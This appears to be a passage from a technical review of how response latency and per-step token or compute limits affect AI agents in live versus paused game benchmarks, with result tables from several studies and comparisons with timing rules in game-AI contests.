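The most committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change. Its lead was small in the slowest world, grew to a peak as the world sped up, and then shrank. The lead was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest settings, so an experiment with only those two would have found no significant disadvantage to reconsidering.

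Pollack explains that in a slow world, few new options turn up and the agent has time to consider them all. In a faster world, reconsidering takes up time that the agent needs for its tasks. Both agents scored very poorly at the highest speeds. An agent completes so few tasks at those speeds that missing a good opportunity matters more, which offsets part of the benefit of thinking less.

The worked example produces a similar curve if the fast policy also needs one tick to act. Its lead over the slow model is then $0.60s - 0.95s^5$. This is negative in a still world, turns positive when $s$ falls below 0.89, peaks at about 0.29 near $s = 0.60$, and returns to zero when the world changes completely at every tick. A fast policy's advantage is greatest when the world changes at an intermediate speed, because even the fast policy acts too late when the world changes very quickly.

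In Pollack's experiment, unlike in the example, the agent that thought less never fell significantly behind, so the ranking didn't reverse within the speeds she tested. She also compared two settings of one agent. This isolates the effect of deliberation better than comparing two unrelated models would, but it is weaker evidence about which of two such models would win.

### The action already under way

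The worked example assumes that the slow model's 95% accuracy carries over to the live game, apart from the situations that change. Ramstedt and Pal show why this may be wrong. In their live scheme, the full state includes the action already under way:

$$x_t = (s_t, a_t).$$

The world moves to $s_{t+1}$ under the pending action $a_t$, whatever the agent chooses now. So the best live policy may need to choose different actions in the same state $s_t$, depending on $a_t$.

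A cursor on a line of squares shows how much this can matter. The cursor starts on square 3 and should stop on square 5. At each tick it can move forward, move back or stay. A perfect rule for the paused game is to move forward below square 5, move back above it and stay on it. If the same rule runs with a delay of one tick, this happens:

| Tick | Square | Pending action | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|
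| 0 | 3 | stay | forward |
| 1 | 3 | forward | forward |
| 2 | 4 | forward | forward |
| 3 | 5 | forward | stay |
| 4 | 6 | stay | back |
| 5 | 6 | back | back |
| 6 | 5 | back | stay |
| 7 | 4 | stay | forward |
| 8 | 4 | forward | forward |

The situation at tick 8 is the same as at tick 2, so the cursor moves back and forth around the target forever. A clumsier rule moves forward from squares up to 3 and stays put from square 4 onwards. It fails the paused game because the cursor stops on square 4. In the live game, the pending action carries the cursor one square further, so it stops on square 5. The two rules are equally fast and the game has no randomness, so the delay alone reverses their ranking.

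The remedy here is to apply the perfect rule to the square the cursor will reach after the pending action. The cursor then stops on square 5, one tick later than in the paused game. An agent can do this only if it knows the pending action and can predict its effect.

A learning algorithm can learn this, but the delay makes learning harder. Ramstedt and Pal point out that a new choice affects neither the next reward nor the next state, so a standard method needs two updates to learn an effect that would otherwise take one. Their algorithm, Real-Time Actor-Critic, is designed around the pending action. On live versions of six simulated control tasks, it learned much faster than Soft Actor-Critic and reached higher scores. On four of the six, it also beat Soft Actor-Critic running without the delay. Ramstedt and Pal think the new algorithm's different network design may explain this result,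 so it doesn't show that the delay was harmless.

### Acting late and acting rarely

A slow agent suffers from acting late and from acting rarely, and Riemer and colleagues separate the two costs. They measure regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy acting at every tick. Apart from the cost of learning, regret has one part due to delay and one due to inaction. If an answer takes $k$ ticks, the worst-case loss from delay for each action grows with

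$$1 - p^k.$$

$p$ is the probability of the most likely next state at the least predictable point of the environment. The expression has the same form as the $s^5$ in the worked example. With $p = 0.9$ and a delay of five ticks, it equals 0.41. Because $p$ describes the least predictable point, the expression can be too pessimistic for an environment that is mostly predictable. Riemer and colleagues also note that randomness matters only if it affects the reward. Leaves blowing across a road, for example, don't matter because they don't change how a car should steer.

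The reward lost to inaction depends on the time between actions. If an agent runs its computations one after another and the default action is a bad choice, it keeps losing reward at the same rate however well it learns to play.

More hardware can remove this second disadvantage, acting less often. Riemer and colleagues run several copies of a model, each on its own processor core, and stagger their starts. If an answer takes five ticks, five copies starting one tick apart can supply an action at every tick, each based on an observation five ticks old. In the 60-tick game, the slow model would then act as often as the fast policy, and the crossover would return to $s \approx 0.91$. The number of copies has to grow roughly in proportion to the response latency.

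The copies can't use the remedy from the cursor game. When one copy starts, the other four haven't finished, so it can't take into account the actions that will take effect before its own. Staggering therefore doesn't remove the loss in performance from acting late. Riemer and colleagues say the best policy for the delayed problem will generally differ from the best one for the original.

The experiments used neural networks of up to a billion parameters that learned to play games by trial and error at about 60 frames a second. In Tetris, where pieces fall whether or not the player acts, a single copy of a large network did no better than random play, but several copies running at staggered times scored much higher. In Pokémon Blue, which lets the player set the pace, staggering still sped up progress.

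The effect of the remaining delay depended on the game. In the Atari game Boxing, the opponent moves unpredictably, and large networks struggled to stay at human level despite acting often. Krull, another Atari game, is predictable enough that large networks beat human players even with a long delay.

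## Does the ranking change when the game keeps running?

The worked example in the previous section predicts that a slow, accurate agent can win a paused game and lose the same game live. Pan and colleagues tested this with GPT-6.1-sol, which reasons before it answers, and Jev, a much faster decision model. Both attempted the same tasks with the game paused, live and sped up.

### Six games on one scale

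RealtimeBench has 30 tasks for each of six types of game: Snake; Tetris; Mario, where a character runs and jumps through a stage; Temple, a running game with lanes and barriers; River, where the player steers and shoots from a plane; and Bird, where the player flaps through gaps between pipes. Each task fixes the stage or random seed, the difficulty, the legal actions and the budget. Pan and colleagues keep ten tasks per game for testing and leave the other twenty for developing agents, for example with the paper's teaching method.

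The models receive the state of the game as text, so they can't fail by misreading an image. The harness may compute distances and timings from the current state, but it can't look ahead in the simulator. Each game gets a score from 0 to 100:

$$q = 100 \times \min\left(\frac{p}{R},\ 1\right).$$

Here $p$ is the agent's furthest progress, which a later failure doesn't reduce, and $R$ is a fixed target for that game. The targets include 85 pieces of food in Snake, 260 cleared lines in Tetris and 25 pipes in Bird. A score of 100 means the agent reached the target, which doesn't necessarily mean it won.

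Pan and colleagues compared the two models under four clocks. The paused clock freezes the game during each response. The live clock runs at a speed they chose for each game, such as a row every 200 to 450 milliseconds in Tetris. The other two run 1.5 times and twice as fast as the live clock. On the three running clocks, the previous action continues until a new answer arrives. The seeds, instructions, legal actions and physics are the same under all four clocks.

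### The reversal

These are the mean scores on the ten test tasks of each game:

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | Jev, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | **48.20** | 29.31 | 6.20 | **21.78** |
| Snake | **42.71** | 39.65 | 0.12 | **14.98** |
| Tetris | **57.08** | 26.65 | 0.00 | **17.73** |
| Temple | **43.91** | 25.70 | 0.63 | **10.86** |
| River | 38.00 | **41.59** | 0.10 | **8.63** |
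| Bird | **33.20** | 6.93 | 2.00 | **7.07** |
| Average | **43.9** | 28.3 | 1.51 | **13.51** |

The ranking reverses in five of the six games. GPT-6.1-sol leads in those five when the games pause, but Jev leads in all six when they keep running. In River, the sixth game, Jev is already slightly ahead with pauses, and GPT-6.1-sol loses nearly all its points there too when the game keeps running.

The mean response latency was 18.97 seconds for GPT-6.1-sol and 0.52 seconds for Jev. In Tetris with pauses, GPT-6.1-sol cleared about 148 lines per game against Jev's 69, but in the live game it cleared none. A live piece falls through a standard 20-row board in four to nine seconds, while GPT-6.1-sol's median answer took 31 seconds, so several pieces had landed by the time it answered. The harness checks whether the chosen placement is still reachable and can query the model again if it isn't, but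 a second answer would take about as long as the first.

Jev also lost about half of its paused average when the game kept running. In Snake its score fell from 39.65 to 14.98, even though 95% of its answers took 0.44 seconds or less and a tick lasts 0.667 seconds. Even answers that fast can miss an update, and a single late turn can end the game.

The ranking reverses between a stopped game and games that run fast for a language model, but the four clocks don't show at what speed the two models would tie. GPT-6.1-sol was already close to zero on the slowest running clock, and no speed was tested between that one and a full stop, so the tie lies somewhere between them. For GPT-6.1-sol's median Snake answer to fit into one tick, the game would have to run 21 times slower, at about one move every 14 seconds. The designers also chose the live speeds, running Temple, for example, at 30% to 70%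 of its original speed.

### Fast models that play badly

Jev's win might suggest that the fastest model always comes first in a live game. Pan and colleagues ran eleven more models on the live clock, and their results contradict this. In the names below, "27B" means that a model has 27 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training:

| Model | Type | Mean latency (s) | Live average |
|---|---|---|---|
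| JevK5 4B | decision | 0.25 | 7.42 |
| StartLux 4B | decision | 0.28 | 12.22 |
| Clef-flash 9B | decision | 0.31 | 7.66 |
| GLiClass 0.4B | decision | 0.40 | 4.42 |
| Open-Jev-2B | decision | 0.41 | 1.65 |
| mini-Jev | decision | 0.47 | 4.01 |
| Jev | decision | 0.52 | 13.51 |
| Clef 27B | decision | 0.65 | 16.34 |
| StartLux 27B | decision | 0.82 | **16.62** |
| decision-model-preview | decision | 0.87 | 3.80 |
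| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | language | 1.60 | 5.95 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | language | 7.72 | 2.44 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | language | 18.97 | 1.51 |

Six models answered in under half a second on average, and five of them scored below 8. The three best models all took longer than half a second. MiMo, a language model, took three to four times as long as GLiClass, Open-Jev-2B and mini-Jev but outscored all three. No model scored above 16.62, which is far from the targets.

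The StartLux models show both the benefit and the drawback of slower answers. The larger model takes about three times as long to answer and has the higher average score, but only because of Tetris (33.12 against 7.89) and Temple (37.16 against 2.04). The smaller model scores higher in the other four games, by the widest margin in Snake (21.53 against 2.35). The larger model's median answer in Snake takes 0.86 seconds, and it is the only decision model whose median exceeds the tick in that game. Other differences between the two models may also matter, but the pattern fits the idea that extra computation helps until it makes a model miss a tick.

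How much speed matters also depends on how hard the decisions are. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) describes live matches between language models in the fighting game *Street Fighter*, where agents that responded 20% faster consistently beat slower ones. The paper attributes this to the game having little strategic depth, so a small model with a good prompt can choose effective moves if it is quick enough. In RealtimeBench, by contrast, a fast model often chooses moves that aren't good enough.

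Only GPT-6.1-sol and Jev played the paused versions, so the evidence for a reversal comes from one pair, whose latencies differ by a factor of about 36. The paused ranking of the other eleven models is unknown. DeepSeek ran with its thinking mode off and MiMo doesn't have one, so GPT-6.1-sol was the only deliberating model in the comparison.

### Bird, and other scores that don't fall

A faster clock should make a game harder. For Jev it mostly did, but not at every step:

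| Game | Paused | Live | 1.5 times faster | 2 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 29.31 | 21.78 | 19.12 | 17.40 |
| Snake | 39.65 | 14.98 | 2.47 | 1.65 |
| Tetris | 26.65 | 17.73 | 19.92 | 4.87 |
| Temple | 25.70 | 10.86 | 5.94 | 5.07 |
| River | 41.59 | 8.63 | 10.15 | 6.17 |
| Bird | 6.93 | 7.07 | 7.73 | 4.53 |

Bird is the only game in which Jev did no worse live than paused. Pan and colleagues suggest the interface may be the reason. The agent picks one of eight complete flap schedules instead of deciding on each flap, and the chosen schedule continues until the next answer. They call this an interpretation because they didn't test the interface separately.

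Jev's score may change little because Jev plays Bird badly even with pauses, so the score has little room to fall when the game keeps running. Jev clears fewer than two pipes per game on every clock, and the difference between its paused and live scores equals about a thirtieth of a pipe. Bird is playable at full speed, since Clef 27B scored 36.80 on the live clock, more than GPT-6.1-sol scored with pauses. The schedules don't prevent a drop for every agent. GPT-6.1-sol used the same interface and fell from about eight pipes to half a pipe, with a median latency of 5.49 seconds.

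The small rises in Tetris and River at 1.5 times the live speed may be noise. Scores on only ten tasks can vary a lot with the choice of tasks. With the same instructions and live clock, Jev scored 20.35 on the ten validation tasks in River and 8.63 on the ten test tasks. In Temple, it scored 3.65 on the validation tasks and 10.86 on the test tasks. The clock comparison uses the same ten tasks at each speed, which removes this source of variation, but network delays and the models' randomness could still affect the scores. The published tables give averages without a margin of error.

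A gap of two points between clocks, or between Clef 27B and StartLux 27B, is therefore too small to support a conclusion. The reversal between paused and live games is much larger. GPT-6.1-sol leads by 18 to 30 points in paused Mario, Tetris, Temple and Bird, but Jev wins every live game. Only in Snake is the paused lead small, at less than three pieces of food.

### When a score reaches the floor

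GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.12 in Snake, 0.63 in Temple and 2.00 in Bird on all three running clocks. A Snake score of 0.12 corresponds to one piece of food in ten games. Four other models also scored 0.12 in Snake on the live clock, including decision models that answer in a fraction of a second. These repeated scores are probably close to what the default action alone earns before the game ends.

Scores this low can't show how much worse a model gets as the world speeds up. Doubling the speed lowered GPT-6.1-sol's average only from 1.51 to 1.47, but the score had almost no room to fall, so the small drop isn't evidence that the model is robust to speed. For the same reason, its last place behind Open-Jev-2B, which scored 1.65, is weak evidence about which of the two is better. GPT-6.1-sol fails mainly because it acts too late, while Open-Jev-2B fails because it chooses badly.

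The observations include information about the clock, so the model reads slightly different text on each clock. A difference in score between clocks therefore combines the effect of the moving world with the effect of the different text. The change in wording can hardly explain a fall from 57 to zero in Tetris, but it could explain some of the small changes in Jev's scores. An experiment could separate the two effects by changing the speed while keeping the clock information the same.

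### An earlier test that hit the floor on both clocks

Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) had already run games both live and paused in *VideoGameBench*. They gave vision-language models ten games from the 1990s, three of them secret, and showed them only the screen and a short description of the goal and the controls. The emulator keeps running while the model thinks. A second version, VideoGameBench Lite, pauses the emulator during that time and includes three of the public test games: the shooting game *Doom II*, the platform game *Kirby's Dream Land* and the adventure game *Link's Awakening*.

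The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, completed 0.48% of the full benchmark and 1.6% of Lite. In both versions the two models reached a single checkpoint, the first one in *Kirby's Dream Land*, worth 4.8% of that game. The Lite score is higher only because that 4.8% is averaged over three games instead of ten, not because pausing helped the models.

Because the checkpoints are so far apart, Zhang and colleagues also estimated by hand how far each model got. Averaging these estimates over the same three games gives a fairer comparison:

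| Model | Live (%) | Paused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.03 | 2.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.02 | 2.07 |
| GPT-4o | 1.22 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 1.22 | 1.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.96 | 1.22 |

By Zhang and colleagues' own estimates, only GPT-4o gained much from the pause in these three games, although they write that every model did considerably better in the paused version. Llama 4 Maverick got equally far in each game with and without the pause, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gained a hundredth of a percentage point in one. GPT-4o was level with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Zhang and colleagues had included for its fast inference, in the live games and moved ahead of it in the paused ones. One would expect this change if GPT-4o was the slower model, but each model played each game only once, and a single run can mislead.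 When Gemini 2.5 Pro played *Kirby's Dream Land* five times, it reached the checkpoint in four of the runs.

The versions also differ in ways other than the pause. In the live Game Boy games, models are prompted for a sequence of button presses, each lasting about a quarter of a second. In Lite, they are prompted for a single press, or several buttons together, lasting half a second. For *Doom II*, the models in Lite receive the last five frames.

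The models could barely play even the games that don't demand quick reactions, such as *Civilization* and *Pokémon Crystal*, where the best result in any game was 0.9%. In *Link's Awakening*, all the models correctly located the door at the bottom of the screen but then kept pressing "down" wherever the character stood. More time to think doesn't help with a mistake like that. A human player who saw one frame at a time, with a delay of at least half a second, reached the first checkpoint in both *Kirby's Dream Land* and *Doom II*, so the interface didn't make progress impossible.

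Running the game in real time can change the ranking only if at least one agent plays well when the game waits. GPT-6.1-sol played well under that condition on RealtimeBench, with text instead of images, but the models of early 2025 did not on VideoGameBench. Those models' scores are now outdated. An unofficial copy of Zhang and colleagues' leaderboard, saved in April 2026, lists only models from the original tests, so it doesn't show how newer ones would do.

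### Benchmarks that stop the clock

Many designers respond to latency by removing it. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on six popular games through an OpenAI Gym-style interface. One of the games, *Super Mario Bros.*, normally runs in real time. Hu and colleagues call it "latency-sensitive" in their slides and pause it until the model responds.

Even when the game waits for an answer, the model has to get the timing right, because a jump that is too short still fails. The model answers with an action and a number of frames, such as a jump that lasts ten frames. Hu and colleagues found that models could describe the right plan, such as jumping over a pipe, but then choose the wrong duration. The models also saw only one image after each action, so if the character was in mid-air, they couldn't tell how high it had jumped.

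The reasoning models o3 and o1 ranked first and second among the 13 models in *lmgame-Bench*. Pan and colleagues classify the suite, which includes Mario and Tetris, as one that advances only after a response, so these results don't show how the models would rank if the games kept running. On RealtimeBench, Tetris was GPT-6.1-sol's best game with pauses and the only one in which it scored nothing live, so a paused Tetris score is an especially poor guide to live play.

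Hu and colleagues also found scores at the floor. Without help, 40% of runs (excluding text-only models) did no better than random moves. With a harness that supplied a readable description of the game and a memory of earlier turns, 86.7% of runs beat random play. In a real-time test, the same models would need similar help before a low score could be attributed to latency.

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers twelve commercial games, including the fighting game *Street Fighter III* and the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Its evaluation also works in steps and runs until the game ends or reaches a limit set in steps, not seconds. It scores *Street Fighter III* by the number of stages the model clears and *StarCraft II* by the model's win rate against the built-in computer opponents. Neither score includes the time a model takes to answer.

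## What does a token or compute limit per step measure?

A benchmark can limit how much a model thinks before each action without including latency in its scores. A limit such as "4,000 tokens per step" can be either a cap or a tick. If it is a cap, the model must stop reasoning after 4,000 tokens and answer, and the environment may be paused while it reasons. A tick means that the environment advances after 4,000 tokens, but the model can continue reasoning.

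Suppose a model needs 6,000 tokens to reach a conclusion:

| Setting | Reasoning behind the action | When the action takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Paused game, cap of 4,000 | unfinished | in the state the model observed |
| Live game, tick of 4,000, no cap | complete | at the second tick, after one default action |
| Live game, tick and cap of 4,000 | unfinished | at the first tick, with no default action |

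Longer ticks don't change the score of a capped agent that already answers within every tick. Real-Time Reasoning Gym, the software by Wen and colleagues, has separate settings for the tick length and the cap. In the Stanford SALT Lab's documentation, the tick is a "timeout" in tokens or seconds, and the cap is an "internal budget".

### How the choice of setting picks the winner

Wen and colleagues used three games, each with easy, medium and hard levels, and varied the difficulty of each game in a different way. In Freeway, the agent crosses lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. The shortest safe route is longer at harder levels. In Snake, the apples disappear after a fixed number of steps, and harder levels have more obstacles. In Overcooked, the agent makes onion soup with a scripted partner, and harder levels have a longer kitchen counter, which makes the work harder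 to plan.

The experiment had two kinds of agent. The reactive agent uses DeepSeek V3, a language model without special training in long reasoning, and produces an action at every tick. The planning agent uses DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, with no cap on its thinking. It takes as many ticks as it needs, then writes a sequence of moves, which the game carries out one per tick. In each setting, each agent played eight versions of the game four times, for a total of 32 runs. A score of 1 is the highest reward any run achieved in that game.

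With a tick of 8,000 tokens, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 on the easy level to 0.39 on the medium level and 0.15 on the hard level. V3 could finish its answers within this tick, so it failed because it chose badly. In one Snake game, it went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three steps later.

In another series of tests, the difficulty stayed at medium and the length of the tick varied:

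| Agent and tick | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent, 32,000 tokens | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Planning agent, 16,000 tokens | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Planning agent, 8,000 tokens | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Planning agent, 4,000 tokens | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Reactive agent, any of these ticks | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The reactive agent had a cap of 4,000 tokens in this series, so it acted at every tick and its score stayed the same. The planning agent scored far higher than the reactive agent at 32,000 tokens per tick and far lower at 4,000. On average, the ranking reversed between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens per tick, or roughly 6 to 13 minutes at the 47 milliseconds per token that Wen and colleagues measured. In Snake, the planning agent needs a longer tick to lead, because the reactive agent is still ahead at 16,000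 tokens.

A researcher could therefore make either agent win by choosing the difficulty and the tick length. On easy levels with a tick of 8,000 tokens, the reactive agent scores 0.89 and the planning agent 0.31. On medium levels with a tick of 32,000 tokens, the planning agent scores 0.92 and the reactive agent 0.39. Changing the difficulty alone can also reverse the ranking. In Freeway with a tick of 8,000 tokens, the reactive agent scores 0.98 on the easy level and the planning agent 0.34. On the hard level, both play badly, but the planning agent scores slightly higher, at 0.10 to 0.06.

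The token limit at which the two versions tie also depends on the model. With the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 on hard levels, the reasoning version averaged 0.81 at 32,000 tokens per tick, against 0.42 for the non-reasoning version. At 16,000 tokens they were nearly level, at 0.44 and 0.42. These experiments are more informative than most because they test enough settings to show where the two curves cross, which can't be seen from a single setting.

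Part of the planning agent's decline may come from its instructions. The Freeway prompt contains the board at the current turn and an instruction to list moves starting from that turn, but no warning that several turns may pass before the list is ready. In a recorded Snake game, the agent didn't account for the snake's movement during its reasoning, and its outdated plan led into a wall. A planning agent told about the delay could have planned from a later position, as with the cursor that had to allow for its pending move.

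Wen and colleagues also had R1 write a short program that chooses the moves. Once written, the program can respond to each new state almost at once. This agent scored 0.70 on medium Freeway with a tick of 8,000 tokens, well ahead of both other agents, because a simple search through the possible routes solves that game. It scored only 0.18 in Snake, where its programs typically looked about five moves ahead, too few to avoid many traps. So a slow model can produce a fast policy if a short program can solve the game.

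### Cutting the reasoning short

Another way to make a reasoning model act at every tick is to cap its reasoning. Budget forcing is a simple method for this, which the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) credits to Muennighoff and colleagues. The version in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) works like this:

1. The harness sets a maximum number of tokens and lets the model reason.
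2. If the model finishes in time, the harness keeps its answer.
3. If the model reaches the limit, the harness adds a marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the words "Final Answer:".
4. The model continues the text from there, which should produce an answer.

The method can also lengthen the reasoning. If a model is about to stop too early, the harness adds a word such as "Wait" and the model continues.

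Wen and colleagues applied budget forcing to R1 and used it as a second reactive agent. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, R1 averaged 0.01 on medium levels, compared with 0.39 for V3. They report that R1 made meaningful moves mainly when its reasoning fit within the cap, and that it usually took no action when cut off.

A forced answer can fail because the model keeps reasoning after the harness prompts it for a final answer. In *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model fine-tuned on examples sometimes kept correcting itself after this prompt until it ran out of tokens mid-sentence. R1 may have done the same.

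The size of the cap matters a great deal. The two series of tests overlap at medium difficulty with a tick of 8,000 tokens, but one used a cap of 4,000 and the other a cap of 8,000:

| Game | R1, cap 4,000 | R1, cap 8,000 | V3, cap 4,000 | V3, cap 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Snake | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Overcooked | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

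Doubling the cap hardly affected V3, but it raised R1's average from almost nothing to 0.29. In Overcooked, R1's score rose from zero to well above V3's. The often-quoted comparison of 0.01 with 0.39 therefore applies to R1 at 4,000 tokens and doesn't show that budget forcing fails in general.

Some models have a built-in thinking budget, which might work better than interrupting them from outside. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.12 on medium Freeway with thinking turned off. With thinking on and a budget equal to the tick, it scored 0.93 at 32,000 tokens and 0.76 at 16,000, but only 0.09 at 8,000 and 0 at 4,000. It often exceeded the budget.

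### Judgement or finishing on time?

R1 could play these games. As a planning agent with a tick of 32,000 tokens, it scored 0.92 at the same difficulty at which it scored 0.01 with the 4,000-token cap. It scored lower with the cap mostly because it rarely finished within it.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, separate finishing from answering well. If $b$ is the token limit and $F(b)$ is the share of answers that finish within it, the accuracy of a capped model is

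$$\text{Acc}(b) = F(b)\,\alpha_c + (1 - F(b))\,\alpha_t.$$

Here $\alpha_c$ is the accuracy when the reasoning finishes, and $\alpha_t$ is the accuracy when the limit cuts it off. The equation is true by definition, but it shows which quantities to measure.

Qwen3-8B, a model whose thinking mode can be turned on or off, was tested on 1,319 school mathematics problems. With thinking on and a limit of 512 tokens, it finished 37.4% of the problems and got 99.0% of those right. It got 31.8% of the rest right, for an overall accuracy of 56.9%. With thinking off and the same limit, it solved 93.1% of the problems and used an average of 152 tokens.

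The low score with thinking on comes mostly from unfinished answers, since the model was nearly always right when it finished. But the problems it finished quickly were probably the easier ones, so it might not have reached 99% on the others with more time. If its accuracy on both finished and unfinished answers didn't change, the model would need to finish about 91% of the problems to match the 93.1%. In the tests, it caught up at a limit of 2,048 tokens.

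Larger models can do worse than smaller ones under a token cap. Qwen3.5-27B finished only 0.7% of its reasoning within 512 tokens and scored 18.4%, but it scored 95.5% with thinking off. In thinking mode at 512 tokens, it would rank below the smaller model because the smaller model writes less.

Unfinished answers can do even more harm in a game, where each move affects the next. If each of a model's answers has a 90% chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row all finish on time is only 35%. One missing move may not matter in Overcooked but can end a game of Snake.

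Forcing every model to answer at the same point can show whether a lead comes from better reasoning. *ThinkBit* (2026) does this with compressed versions of the small language model Qwen3-1.7B on 500 mathematics problems. With up to 32,000 tokens and no forced answer, a 0.52-gigabyte version solved 39.0% of the problems and a 0.78-gigabyte version solved 27.8%. When forced to answer after 16,000 tokens, they were level at 41.0% and 41.4%, so the smaller version's earlier lead came from finishing more often.

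The cap must also leave room for the answer. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compares a total limit of 512 tokens with a harness that ends the reasoning after 512 tokens and then allows another 1,500 for the answer. In the paper's first study, the total limit cut off many answers in six combinations of model and task. With the harness, the share of answers that the software could read rose in all six, by 15 to 66 percentage points. Some of this gain may come from the larger total allowance rather than from ending the reasoning at a fixed point.

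A different model can also answer when the first reaches its limit. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, stopped seven reasoning models after 1,500 tokens on multiple-choice questions. They either forced the same model to answer or gave roughly the last 1,000 tokens of its reasoning to Jev, the decision model that beat GPT-6.1-sol in the live games. Accuracy was 71.7% with forced answers and 75.8% with Jev, compared with 76.9% when the models reasoned to the end. On the questions where the limit interrupted the reasoning, accuracy was 8.6 percentage points higher with Jev than with forced answers.

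Jev got 68.0% right from the questions alone, so part of its lead comes from its own knowledge. Still, the result shows that unfinished reasoning can contain useful information that a forced answer misses. A low score after a cut can therefore be partly due to how the harness obtains the answer.

Finishing on time is a useful skill in a live world, and an agent that knows its limit can show good judgement by stopping early. But the Freeway prompt for the reactive agent explains the rules and asks for one move without mentioning a token limit, so R1 had no way to know that it should hurry. A test of time management should tell the model how much time it has, report the share of finished answers separately from their quality, and include the same model with thinking off.

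### Milliseconds and instructions in game contests

Contests between game-playing programs had to limit computation long before language models took part. The General Video Game AI competition gave its agents 40 milliseconds per move. At 10 milliseconds per token, a language model could generate four tokens in that time. Because the competition used a single limit, its results couldn't show how much of the difficulty came from the games and how much from the time limit.

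The StarCraft contest at AIIDE (2025), a conference on artificial intelligence in games, allows a program 42 milliseconds per frame. Its rules count 86,400 frames as one hour of play, so a frame represents about 42 milliseconds of game time. A program loses the game if it takes more than 10 seconds on a single frame, more than one second on ten frames, or more than 55 milliseconds on 320 frames. GIST CILab's *2023 Rules* (2023), for another StarCraft contest, have the same 42-millisecond limit and the same penalties for frames over 10 seconds and over one second.

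These rules differ from both a cap and a tick. The game waits for a slow program, but a program that makes it wait too often loses. A model that blocked one frame for 20 seconds would lose immediately. The limit applies to the function the game calls at each frame, so it would not by itself prevent a program from reasoning in the background while returning quick answers. AIIDE also forbids internet access, which excludes commercial models that run on their makers' servers.

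A faster machine can do more computation in the same number of milliseconds. In *timing restrictions* (2011), a discussion about an earlier StarCraft contest, a participant asked about the hardware because he feared his program might run too slowly on it. The organiser pointed to the published specifications and advised participants to have their programs measure time as they ran.

The competition in microRTS, a small strategy game, controls hardware more strictly. Its *General Rules* allow 100 milliseconds per game cycle and require both programs in a match to run on the same computer. A program must stop all its threads when its time is up, so that it can't compute during its opponent's time and its opponent can use the whole processor.

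The fighting game in Ritsumeikan University's *Rules of the game* uses a tick instead. It runs in real time at 60 frames per second, so each frame lasts less than 17 milliseconds, and the game doesn't wait for the players.

Battlecode, a programming contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, counts instructions instead of time. Players write code for a team of robots in Java, and the computer translates it into simple instructions called bytecodes. cory.li's *Java bytecode hacking for fun and profit* explains how an earlier version of the system counted them. Before a match, the system calculated the number of bytecodes in each block of code and inserted a checkpoint at the end. During the match, the checkpoints added up these numbers and stopped the robot's code when the total passed the limit.

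Under the rules of Battlecode (2026), a robot that uses up its bytecodes loses the rest of its turn, and its computation resumes on its next turn. The robots take turns, but the game continues while a robot is partway through a long calculation, so the limit is a tick measured in computation, much like the token clock of Wen and colleagues. One team gives the limit as 17,500 bytecodes per turn in its Battlecode (2026) postmortem and says that exceeding it effectively wastes a turn.

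The bytecode count is the same on a fast computer and a slow one, but players can lower it without changing the robot's decisions. The team's postmortem describes "loop unrolling", in which players write out repeated steps one after another to save the bytecodes that a loop needs for its own bookkeeping. Similarly, a token limit favors a model that expresses its reasoning in fewer words, even if the reasoning is no better.

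Battlecode once penalized computation directly. Under the 2013 rules, available from MIT OpenCourseWare (2013), each robot used two units of its team's power per turn, but the team got part of this back if the robot used fewer bytecodes than its limit. A robot that computed nothing used only one unit. The rules therefore penalized computation even when it finished on time, as the cost term does in Russell and Wefald's formula. Under a plain cap, an agent gains nothing by stopping before it reaches the limit.

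### What each budget makes equal

These budgets constrain a small policy and a large model differently. Suppose the policy has 2 million parameters and takes 20 milliseconds per decision, while the language model has 27 billion parameters, generates 100 tokens a second and writes 2,000 tokens per decision. As a rule of thumb, a network needs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each pass, so the policy needs about 4 million operations per decision and the language model needs about 54 billion per token.

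**An equal limit in milliseconds** gives both agents the same amount of world time. In 42 milliseconds, the policy can make two decisions and the model can generate four tokens, but the model performs about 27,000 times as many operations, probably on much more expensive hardware. This limit is useful for testing how two complete systems would perform in a live world, but it doesn't show which uses computation more efficiently.

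**Equal instructions** give both agents the same amount of computation. The model's 2,000 tokens take as many operations as 27 million decisions by the policy. Running the policy that many times doesn't improve its choice, because it repeats the same calculation. With a simulator, it could use the extra passes to try out possible futures, but then it would be a planner rather than a reactive policy. If the budget is small enough to suit the policy, the model can't produce even one token. Operation counts also don't account for differences in how quickly a machine can carry out the operations.

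**Equal token limits** allow two language models roughly the same length of text, but not the same amount of computation. Each token from the 27-billion-parameter model takes about 13 times as many operations as one from a 2-billion-parameter model. Like the token clock, a token limit doesn't affect the policy and works best for comparing different ways of using one model.

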